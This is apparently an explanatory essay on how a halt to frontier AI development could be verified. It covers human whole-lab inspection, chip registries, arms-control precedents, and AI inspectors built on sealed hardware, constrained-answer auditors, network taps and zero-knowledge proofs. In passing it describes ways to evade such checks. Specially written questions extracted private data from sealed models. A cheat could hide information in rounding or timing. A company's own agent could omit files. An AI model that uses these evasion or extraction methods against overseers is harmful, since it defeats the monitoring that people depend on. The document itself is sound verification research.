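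Plan A and MIRI's draft agreement are much more specific than the immune system, which answers part of Yudkowsky's complaint, but neither has settled the politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that verification can't give either superpower a reason to stay in Plan A as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. For example, a government might join because it was behind and leave when it thought it could win.

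### A weak part of a strong whole

Stopping every dangerous project takes a great deal of power. If the AI has to supply that power, Yudkowsky's argument is sound, because the AI's safety can't come from being weak. But the argument doesn't rule out a weak system that gives powerful people the information they need to stop those projects themselves.

A comment on Critch's first post describes the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler with unlimited political power would need no AI. Any realistic plan falls between these extremes, and less of one ability means needing more of the other. The inspection plan is close to the political end because it needs little power from the AI and an enormous amount of cooperation from governments.

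Yudkowsky's more recent proposals are also at that end. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), he called for a global treaty to restrict the specialised hardware used for advanced AI, arguing that shutting down one company or one country's data centres would not change where the world was heading. This is consistent with his 2022 argument, because the power would come from states, which could sign the treaty without waiting for better AI. He still believes that force is necessary, and the piece opens with a quotation tracing tax law back to the threat of a gun.

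The resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, include *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft offers terms that major governments could adopt if they recognised the danger of superintelligence. On that view, governments first have to believe in the danger, and better inspection won't persuade them.

Whether an AI inspector would be decisive therefore depends heavily on what governments want. The chances in this table are invented.

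| What the leading governments want | Chance of a lasting halt without an AI inspector | Chance with one |
|---|---|---|
| To win, whatever their rivals do | 2% | 2% |
| To stop together, but without foreign experts in their data centres | 5% | 50% |
| To stop together, with human inspectors if necessary | 50% | 55% |

The inspector determines the outcome only in the middle row. Supporters have to show that this row resembles the real world, and leaders' fear of AI wouldn't be enough. Better evidence would be a government that offered to stop if it could check its rivals, but refused human inspectors because of what they might learn. Supporters also need a system narrow enough to be safe that can still catch a determined cheat, and an answer to Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse to take part.

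Yudkowsky's side also has a burden of proof if it wants to rule out weak parts as well as weak acts. It would have to show that any AI able to do the inspecting would itself be dangerous, or that governments would keep racing even if they could verify a halt. *AGI Ruin* mostly assumes that the other racers don't want to stop. Its main example is Facebook AI Research, whose leaders in 2022 openly disdained talk of AGI safety. That example looks dated now that Meta's chief scientist has signed "Pacing the Frontier", but governments are the ones that would have to agree to a halt.

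## The case that human inspectors could already do the job

Governments may not need an AI inspector if they can use human ones. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown now by letting each other's inspectors into their AI companies, and that they lack only the political will. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Their article came out eight days after "Pacing the Frontier" called for new technical tools.

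Choussat and Khoja would let inspectors see secrets rather than rely on devices to protect that information during inspection. They accept that such devices are not ready. Many people say a slowdown has to wait for better equipment, because the devices can't yet withstand a hostile state, which might extract a chip's secret keys or even use a laser to change the data inside it.

### Whole-lab inspection

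Under a proposal called whole-lab inspection, each government would send inspectors to work inside the other's leading AI companies and data centres. The inspectors could examine the hardware and question employees, and would have read-only access to each company's messages, work logs, code and records of what its chips were doing. An inspector would see about as much as the company's head of information security.

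Choussat and Khoja expect this to be easy to set up because the companies already watch themselves closely. Most record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help automate the work, and they keep logs of their experiments. A company would mostly need to let the inspectors read what it already stores.

If the rule forbids large training runs, inspectors could list the jobs that use the most computing power, ask what each one is for, and compare the answers with the job's code and the messages of the staff who started it. A company hiding a run would have to fake a purpose, code and messages that all agreed, and its employees would have to keep the story straight in interviews. Ordinary regulation already uses inspectors who stay on site. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time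 inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

The inspectors could also check subtler rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on their own. They could look at post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its first large run. A treaty might allow post-training for medicine but forbid it for general coding ability. Choussat and Khoja would also have inspectors prevent AI systems from starting training runs themselves, which seems to need more than read-only access, because an inspector who can only read can report such a run but can't stop it.

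Inspectors with access to known labs could still miss unknown ones. To find those, Choussat and Khoja rely mainly on sales records, which Plan A would also use. Governments would compare the number of chips made and sold with the number at declared sites to find any that were missing. They would also check satellite images and electricity use. Choussat and Khoja think joint inspection could support many years of delay, but they don't estimate how often it would catch a state determined to cheat.

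### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how states could track AI chips with almost no new technology. Each country would declare the data centres that hold AI chips and enter every chip in a registry of owners and locations. Inspectors would visit to check the entries, and cameras and guarded perimeters would catch anyone who moved chips out between visits. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that a registry could be ready in less than a year, but that chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away.

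Inspectors can check a random sample instead of counting every chip. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random from the declared list and ask to see them, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). They can do this by hand, without AI.

The registry would be harder to start than to maintain. Companies had sold millions of AI chips with no central record of where they went, whereas new chips come from fewer than 20 factories. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which they think are too easy to hide unless they are very large.

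Counting chips shows where they are but not what they are doing. Limiting the connections between them would partly solve this. Inspectors could insist, for example, that chips sit in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text of a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and the inspectors would not need to see any code.

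However, they are more cautious than Choussat and Khoja. They think access can often substitute for technology, but most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, and they consider it difficult overall to verify that a known data centre is not doing a large training run. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with possible equivalents for AI. It rates hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now because no international body has the power to require companies to report their chips. This supports the view that politics is the main obstacle.

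### Whether the secrets leak anyway

Whole-lab inspection lets inspectors who work for a rival read almost everything, so checking compliance seems to conflict with protecting secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that the rival can already get most of this information. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and companies post their breakthroughs on internal message boards. Even a company that stopped all this would still face bribed or threatened employees, hackers, and spyware hidden in its hardware.

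This reply matters because secrets should count against inspection only if the rival would not have learned them anyway. In the payoff example, both sides refused inspection that exposed secrets worth 2.5 to each. If spies and departing employees already give away 2.0 of that, inspection exposes only a further 0.5, and both sides would sign. Leaks could therefore make human inspectors acceptable for much the same reason that secrecy would make an AI inspector acceptable.

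Some information does leak. Mahmood (2026) told a US House committee about growing efforts by Chinese companies to copy American models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. But distillation doesn't reveal the stronger model's source code, the experiments that failed or the layout of the data centre. An inspector could learn all of these, and some would be useful for sabotage.

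The reply also makes it hard to explain why anyone needs inspectors. If American and Chinese spies could read nearly everything inside each other's labs, both governments would already know whether the other had a forbidden project. Choussat and Khoja could respond that bribing a single engineer is enough to steal a valuable method, while showing that a lab has no forbidden project requires looking at almost everything in it. That is fair, but it implies that inspectors would learn much more than spies do now. The argument about leaks also applies mostly to companies. An intelligence agency that runs AI on its own computers probably has fewer leaks and more to lose.

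### Inspectors on enemy soil

Nuclear arms control is the best evidence that rivals can accept inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states over the following 13 years. The first inspection took place less than seven months after the two leaders signed the treaty. A Federation of American Scientists history records that American teams covered 129 Soviet sites in the first 60 days of inspections.

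Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile plants. The Americans lived beside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. By the time inspections under a later treaty ended in December 2009, Americans had been inspecting nuclear sites in the Soviet Union and then Russia for more than 20 years.

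This record shows that hostile powers can agree to inspections and arrange them in less than a decade, but it is less reassuring about secrecy. Under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while the host country kept them covered, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. This let inspectors learn the number without seeing the design. Counting AI chips is similar. But a company's code often determines whether a training run breaks the rule, and reading that code is more like uncovering a warhead and opening it.

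Countries can also withdraw their consent to inspections. The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* says that for three years in a row, the State Department reported that it had not detected Russia breaking out of the treaty's limits but couldn't confirm without inspections that Russia was keeping to the limit on warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will be "roaming around each other's territories anytime in the near future", and suggests relying more on satellites.

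Choussat and Khoja could take this as support for their view, since the inspections worked until a government stopped them for political reasons. The Aerospace Corporation (2024), an American research organisation, found similarly that in talks on weapons in space, verification was often blamed for failures that had more to do with politics and strategy. But a government may be willing to accept a limit and still be unwilling to have foreign officials in its buildings. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control agreements during the Cold War, and that the IAEA agreed its model inspection rules only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. The seven months of the INF Treaty followed decades of Soviet refusal to accept on-site inspection.

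### Whose inspectors they would be

For *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues looked for patterns in a dataset of 99 verification mechanisms from arms control treaties between 1959 and 2015. They did this at a two-day event held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. They found that in treaties between two parties, the parties did the checking in 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95%. In treaties with more parties, the parties did the checking in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty did it in 26%, and an existing outside body did it in 21%.

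If an agreement between the United States and China followed the usual pattern, each country would send its own officials as inspectors, and they would have the most reason to pass on what they learn. A neutral body would reduce that problem. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that its findings would also be harder to dismiss as political, and they favour a new international body for AI. However, creating one could take years, which is too long for a treaty meant to stop a race.

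International bodies also carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the dataset (checks that follow a suspicion or an accusation), although they ran only 21% of all the mechanisms. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but Scher notes that no member ever has. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states are reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector. They would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to make the accusation.

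The dataset covers only treaties that states concluded, so it can't show how many proposed treaties failed because somebody refused inspectors. But it suggests that large inspection systems tend to move away from relying on people alone. International bodies used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

### Too much to read

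A warhead inspector could see everything they had to inspect in one afternoon. An AI company produces far more than anyone can read, especially once AI agents do much of its research. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and each writes 50 pages of logs a day. If an inspector can read 500 pages a day, reading all the logs would take 1,000 inspectors.

Choussat and Khoja would have inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing power. That should work for large training runs, but not for a ban on certain kinds of research, because important experiments can be small. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the new algorithms behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. In a company with 100,000 chips, such an experiment would be far down the inspectors' list.

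Inspectors also need to understand what they read. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could solve much of this recruitment problem by raising pay. Paying 200 inspectors $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, which is modest next to AI projects that cost billions. Keeping their knowledge current would be harder, because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention have stayed largely the same since 1997.

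Automation also weakens the methods that depend on people disclosing what they know. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94%. With 20 people, it would be about 18%. Real employees' decisions are not independent, and a state would choose its 20 carefully, so the second figure is probably too high for a secret project. Baker and colleagues expect some people, including managers and data centre maintenance staff, to remain even if AI replaces the engineers, but many of them might not know what the computers were doing.

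To handle the volume of material, Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors might direct the company's own AI agents, or outside ones they trust, to search its records for possible violations and pass these to people for review. Scher similarly thinks automated methods such as AI review of code would work best for declared companies, though he puts more faith in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for secret projects. So the leading proposal for human inspection already includes an AI that reads the evidence and reports what it finds. It also has some of the same trust problems, because a company's own agent could leave out a crucial file.

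### What an AI inspector would add

The two proposals differ mainly in whether people from the rival country also see the evidence. An AI inspector that worked as its supporters hope would disclose less and cost less to run, and it could examine a day's work the same day. But human inspectors could start sooner, because the two governments would have to build, test and agree on an AI system before using it.

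The payoff example can show when these differences would decide whether a deal is possible. Let s be the value of the secrets that inspection reveals, beyond those that would leak anyway, and c the running cost of inspection to each side. As before, both sides will sign only if s + c is less than 2. Once they have signed, cheating has a lower expected payoff than complying if p, the chance of catching it in time, is more than one third. An honest side and a cheat both bear s and c, so these don't affect the choice of whether to cheat. Delay lowers p, because finding a project after it has succeeded is no better than missing it.

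An AI inspector is decisive if it passes both tests and human inspectors fail at least one. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Human inspectors alone | AI inspector | Is the AI decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets leak anyway, and people do most of the research | s + c = 0.8, p = 60% | s + c = 0.3, p = 70% | No, both would work |
| Governments keep their secrets well | s + c = 2.7, p = 60% | s + c = 0.3, p = 70% | Yes, because it discloses less |
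| Secrets leak anyway, but AI does most of the research | s + c = 0.8, p = 20% | s + c = 0.3, p = 70% | Yes, because it is faster |

Where AI does most of the research, human inspectors could also succeed by having AI agents read the logs for them, as Choussat and Khoja suggest. AI would still be decisive, but it would assist people who could see everything themselves. Only governments that keep their secrets well would need an inspector that reveals less to the other side than a person would.

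Russia has recently shown that a government can accept a limit without accepting inspectors. After it suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep to the treaty's main limits, and in 2025 it offered to do so for a year after the treaty expired, but without verification. Russia said it suspended the treaty because of American support for Ukraine and other hostile acts by the West. A more discreet inspector would not have removed either reason, even though Russia is close to the sort of government for which an AI inspector might be decisive.

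## How an AI inspector can check secrets without revealing them

A government will accept an AI inspector only if it is sure that the inspector will reveal fewer of its secrets than a human inspector would. It can't rely on a promise from the inspector's makers, because they may work for the rival. The system's design has to protect the secrets, and both sides have to be able to check that it does. Researchers have published several designs since early 2025, which differ mainly in how much hardware both sides have to trust.

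### A model as the go-between

Two people who want to know which of them is richer, without telling each other what they own, can each give a figure to a friend they both trust. The friend names the richer one and keeps the figures private. Rival governments rarely have a third party they both trust. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao found a way for two millionaires to get the answer without a third party, by exchanging encrypted messages.

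Yao's method and its successors, which cryptographers call secure multi-party computation, require the question to be written as a circuit, a fixed series of simple logical operations. This works well for structured questions. For example, two companies could count the age groups in which they both have customers. Each would mark every age group with a one or a zero, and the circuit would only have to count the groups that both marked with a one. But nobody knows how to write a small circuit for "Is this job a disguised attempt to train a forbidden model?", because the answer depends on what the code and messages mean.

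A language model can handle such questions, and a whole model can run under encryption. However, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports that one such method takes about five minutes to generate each token (a word or part of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the friend's job to an AI model running in the open, but inside a closed system called a trusted capable model environment. The parties agree beforehand on the model, its instructions, and the allowed inputs and outputs. For the millionaires, the inputs would be two whole numbers and the only allowed outputs would be "first" and "second".

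The model must not keep any information from one use to the next, or it could carry one party's data to another. Information must enter and leave only by fixed routes, and the parties must be able to confirm that the system is using the model and instructions they agreed on. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues imagine an extreme version in which engineers build the model as a physical chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, wipe its memory after each use and limit its output to a number from one to ten.

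One of their examples resembles a treaty inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords unencrypted, and the company wants to keep its code private. Both approve the model's instructions, and the model reads the code and the database but can output only yes or no. An AI inspector would do the same for a rival government, checking for forbidden training runs instead of unencrypted passwords.

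The drawback is that nobody can prove that the model will answer correctly, whereas cryptographers can prove that Yao's method will. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, to check whether colourings of 1,000 random networks were correct, meaning that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time. When it accepted a colouring, it was right 83% of the time, but it accepted only 14% of the correct colourings. An inspector like that would refuse to clear most honest sites. Current models are far better. But Gemini did better at writing a program to check the colours than at checking them itself, which suggests that an inspector should still leave exact calculations to ordinary programs and keep its own judgment for questions of meaning.

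### Hashes and attestation

The practical designs rely heavily on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, often 256 bits long however large the file is. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. A company can therefore hand over a hash today and keep the file, and if it later produces an altered file, the hashes won't match. (A rival could confirm a file that was easy to guess by hashing each guess, so designers can mix in random data first.)

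Many designs also use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that other programs on the same machine can't read or change. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips with this feature. A procedure called remote attestation can show a distant verifier which program the sealed part is running. The verifier sends a new random number. The chip hashes the program, combines the hash with the random number and signs the result with a secret key stored in the hardware. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the program both sides approved. Because the random number is new, an old signature would fail the check.

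Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether its answers are right or safe to release. Duddu and He ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on sealed Intel and Nvidia hardware and gave them private documents. The hardware kept outsiders from reading the documents in memory, but a hostile user could still extract private details with specially written questions, which worked in 49% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task.

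Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. This reduced the leaks to between 0% and 4%, but lowered scores on general knowledge tests by up to 5.3 percentage points. Attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time. Checking an answer took 8.6 seconds, and rewriting one took another 29.4 seconds.

A leak rate of a few percent might be acceptable for a hospital's records, but not for an intelligence agency, which would expect its rival to ask thousands of questions. These models could leak whole passages because they answered in free text. If a simple program blocks all output except a few permitted words, the model can't recite a document even when somebody tricks it into generating the text.

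### Agentic Witnessing

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) builds an inspection system around that kind of filter, using three AI agents. The prover holds the private files, the verifier asks questions to check something about them, and the auditor reads the files inside a sealed environment and answers. The auditor's code is public, so both sides can examine it before using it.

The prover first signs a ticket that contains the time, a one-time random number and limits on the session, such as 40 questions and 50 file requests per question. The auditor's chip attests to its program and to the ticket. The prover then hashes every file and gives the auditor a signed list of the hashes. After that, the prover can't change a file undetected, because the audit stops if a file doesn't match its listed hash.

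The verifier breaks a broad question, such as whether some code does what a paper describes, into narrow ones. To answer each one, the auditor can list, search and read the files. The auditor may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and the verifier never learns its reasons.

The prover and auditor both keep a record of their exchange as a chain of hashes:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the auditor's latest request, aᵢ is the prover's reply, and Hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of everything before them. Changing any message would change every hash after it. Both agents sign the record as they go, and the verifier receives a signed certificate for each answer. The full log, including the auditor's reasoning, is in a file that only the prover can decrypt, perhaps to show a court. This protects the prover's secrets, but a verifier who suspects a mistake can't see how the auditor reached its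 answer unless the prover agrees.

The four permitted answers limit what the verifier can learn. Each answer carries at most 2 bits (log₂4), so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, or about ten typed characters. A dishonest verifier could ask whether the first bit of a secret 256-bit key is a 1, then the second, and so on, but it would run out of questions long before it had the whole key. If the auditor could answer only "true" or "false", the limit would be 40 bits.

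This limit holds even if somebody takes control of the model, as long as the filter works and the verifier learns only from the answers. The time an answer takes could also reveal something, since a long delay suggests that the auditor had to read many files. Rowstron suggested making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this in. At that speed, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

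Small leaks also add up. One session of 40 questions a day could reveal up to 29,200 bits in a year, or about two pages of text. Some bits are also worth far more than others. If a verifier asked whether a company had found a way to train models at half the usual cost, the answer could be worth more than any ten characters of its code. Rowstron notes that the system could let the prover approve each question first. This would help, but the two sides would then have to agree on the questions.

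### The test on 21 codebases

Rowstron tried the system on 21 computer science papers with public code, treating the code as secret. Each audit covered five broad questions and took 20 to 85 minutes. Rowstron then repeated the audits with the wrong paper for each codebase to test whether the auditor would approve anything.

| Question | Right paper | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no |
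| Is there good evidence that the code produced the results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |

These are good results, especially the 42 correct rejections. The few negative answers about the right papers also seemed justified when Rowstron looked into them. In an audit of Rowstron's own project, the system found that the code did not yet include the limit on questions described in the draft paper.

The other three questions were vaguer and covered whether the code seemed complete and tested, whether it was production or prototype quality, and whether it implemented cryptography correctly. The answers shouldn't depend on which paper the verifier has, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. In one case the auditor called a codebase complete although another tool found that its source files were empty shells. A treaty that limited the size of training runs would mostly need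 answers to precise questions, while one that permitted safety research but banned research to make models more capable would depend on vague ones.

That other tool, which Rowstron used as a check, was Gemini CLI, a Google coding assistant with open access to the code and papers. Its answers matched all of the auditor's answers to the two questions in the table and differed from 11 of the other 63. However, the auditor also used a Gemini model, so the two could have made the same mistakes. Nobody in the test was trying to deceive the auditor.

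Seven of the 21 audits took more than the 40 questions the example limit allows, so a strict limit could stop an honest verifier from finishing. The longest audit took 54 questions, which could leak at most 108 bits, still a tiny amount.

Two parts of the test fell well short of what a treaty would need. The computer had no sealed environment, so Rowstron simulated one. The auditor also sent the contents of files to Google's servers, because small models that could run locally were not as good. No government would let an inspector do that with its secret code. Duddu and He used real sealed hardware, but with much weaker models. A treaty inspector would have to run a strong model inside real sealed hardware, which neither test did. Rowstron expects the leading AI companies to offer their models inside such hardware soon.

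### A plan that both sides sign

The two sides still have to agree on exactly what the inspector will do. In an open-source prototype released in July 2026, they write a plan, somewhat like a contract, that lists the data each side will supply, every step the system will take and what it will release at the end. Some steps are instructions to a particular open model, and others are short programs that both sides can read line by line.

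Both sides sign the plan, encrypt their data so that only the sealed environment can open it, and send the plan and data to that environment. Neither side can change the plan without the other's signature, and attestation would fail if anyone changed the program that carries it out.

In the demonstration, a user supplies her conversations with a chatbot, and an AI company may ask what share of them concern work. The system first checks that the question is within the agreed subject. It sorts the conversations, uses ordinary code to look for personal details, does not report on groups smaller than three, and releases only the totals. A plan for a treaty could end with a few lines of code that allow only a yes or no, so each run would reveal at most one bit. The design also lets a party appeal if it thinks the model has wrongly accused it.

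The prototype runs its example plans from start to finish in a real sealed environment. But it doesn't yet protect its users' data, because anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and see what each has supplied. It may also lose plans and data when it restarts, and no hostile user has seriously tested it. The prototype is therefore good evidence that two parties can turn an agreement into a program, but not evidence that the program would keep a state's secrets.

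### Why rivals would not trust the same chip

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese official would have to believe that no American agency had copied the signing key or altered the hardware. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Duddu and He assume that all parties trust the manufacturer, and they leave out attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

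*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, recommends that researchers largely give up on chips that two rival states would both trust. A saboteur can weaken a chip during manufacture by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. This adds no parts and leaves the layout unchanged, so it would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and, according to Cankaya, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

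A machine can inspect a secret object and release only a verdict. A system called CIVET did this by analysing radiation measurements from nuclear warheads and giving inspectors a pass or fail result without the measurements. It used simple hardware that both sides could examine, but such hardware would be far too weak to run a large AI model.

In the MIRI design, each side trusts only its own computers. Both sides' computers process the same data, and the system releases a verdict only if their results match. The parts that both sides must trust do no computing. They include one-way links, shielded enclosures and splitters that send the light from one optical fibre into two. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

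### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks an AI company's chatbot to summarise a contract. The request enters a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips through a monitored fibre, and the summary leaves the same way. A splitter sends a copy of the light to the verifier's network tap, a small device with fixed circuits and no software for an attacker to change. The tap hashes the traffic in slices, without identifying where the customer's request begins or ends.

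The company doesn't trust the tap, so it computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that the tap sends only those hashes. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its light pulses. To prevent this, the company's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back into new light before sending it on. Another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's device, which can check whether the company altered the hashes.

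The verifier now has the hashes, while the company keeps the traffic and a manifest of what it claims each slice contains. Months later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to a sealed room in the company's data centre. If these include hashes of the slices with the contract summary, the company must supply the original traffic and anything else needed to repeat the work. The company couldn't have known which slices the verifier would choose, and it can't substitute others because their hashes wouldn't match.

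The room contains at least three separate computer systems, one from each side and one from a third party. Each system checks the hashes, reconstructs the request and reruns the declared model to see whether the model produces the same summary. Inspection software then checks whether the treaty permits the model and this use of it. If the systems agree, their verdict leaves the room through a link with the same protections as the tap's. If every check passes, the verifier might receive only the hashes it asked about.

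If the company can't supply matching traffic, it fails the check. A different summary could mean that the company used another model or lied about its settings, or that there was a technical fault. If the three systems disagree, no verdict is released and people have to investigate. The verifier could rig its system to disagree, which would leak one bit of information, so Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a maximum number of such disagreements.

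Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated for a state to trust fully, even if it made them itself. The design therefore uses a fast chip only for the calculation and a small trusted chip for the check. The trusted chip sends the fast one the request but not the company's claimed result, then compares the two results itself. It would be hard for a sabotaged chip to fake a match with a result it never received.

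The comparison works best if the second run exactly matches the first. This is hard because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. AI chips make billions of such additions, in an order that depends on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. If inspectors accepted any result that was close enough, a cheat could hide information in the small differences.

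*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that software can exactly reproduce the results of inference on several types of Nvidia chip, without using the same type of chip, if it knows how the original calculation was set up. The company would have to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions and how it divided the work, but only the number of requests processed together keeps changing during normal use.

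Most of this system needs no AI inspector. Ordinary programs can compare hashes, repeat calculations and check whether a model is on an approved list. An AI would be useful where checking compliance requires interpreting meaning, for example if the treaty permitted a model but banned using it to plan cyberattacks. AI inspectors are therefore more likely to be decisive for treaties that govern how people use AI than for those that only restrict which models they may run.

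The company's secrets are most at risk in the sealed room, because the verifier's own programmable computers handle the company's models there. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter. The room might hold only three racks of equipment, so securing it would be much easier than sealing a whole data centre, but the company would still need guards, sensors and checks on everyone who entered.

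The payoff example gives a rough idea of how good the seal has to be. Inspection by people exposed secrets worth 2.5 to each side in that example, and a discreet inspector reduced this loss to 0.2. If the seal had a one in ten chance of failing completely, the expected loss would be 0.43 (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.5). That is far below the loss of 2 at which a side would refuse to sign, though a military that planned for the worst case might refuse anyway.

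### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the sealed room. It lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. The prover shows that it knows a secret w for which C(x, w) = y, where C is a public calculation, x is a public input and y is a public result. In the contract example, x could be the request, y the summary and w the numbers that make up the company's model. The verifier would learn that the declared type of model produced the summary, but would not learn the numbers.

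The rival's computers would never handle the company's secrets, and the protection would come from mathematics. The difficulty is the amount of computing the proofs require. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. Proving every answer would take almost 160 million chips, or nearly 800 times as many as the fleet has.

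Random checks are much more feasible, since 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. In the zkLLM results, proving time also grows more slowly than model size. A model 100 times larger would take about ten times as long, or a little over two hours per proof.

A proof could also cover the inspector's own work. C would be an inspection model that both sides had approved, w the company's secret logs and y the verdict. In the earlier example, the company's 10,000 AI agents together wrote 500,000 pages of logs a day. At 500 tokens a page, zkLLM's speed implies that about 1,200 chips could prove an inspection of every page. A leading AI company could afford that many chips, but the inspector would be a 13-billion-parameter model that read about four pages at a time, and it would probably miss a violation spread across many files. The proof also wouldn't show that the logs were genuine,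 so that would need separate evidence.

Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so an ordinary proof won't reproduce the chips' results exactly. Simulating the rounding inside a proof might solve this, but nobody knows how much computation it would add. Most current systems also require the company to reveal the structure of its model, such as the number of layers, though researchers have found a way to hide this for some image-recognition networks. Cankaya therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second plan, to adopt if they become efficient and flexible enough.

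### What has been built

Several parts of an inspection system exist, but nobody has combined them into one that two rival states could use.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed hardware | Commercial chips, and Duddu and He's prototype | A chip that rival states would both trust |
| AI auditor with fixed answers | Rowstron's test on 21 codebases | A test with real sealed hardware and a dishonest prover |
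| Jointly signed plan | A working open-source prototype | Secure accounts and tests by hostile users |
| Network taps | Ordinary taps at stock exchanges and telephone companies | A version that releases only hashes and resists a hostile state |
| Exact repetition of AI work | Cankaya's software for inference | A faster version, and an equivalent for training |
| Sealed room with each side's computers | A design | A prototype, and a safe way to install and power it |
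| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model | Lower costs and exact results for leading models |

Cankaya wants the MIRI system to use existing parts, so that companies could add it to their data centres within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets, not estimates from a finished system. The cost of the taps depends partly on how much traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, which researchers still have to measure. The working paper also describes its account of possible attacks as underdeveloped and invites security experts to correct it.

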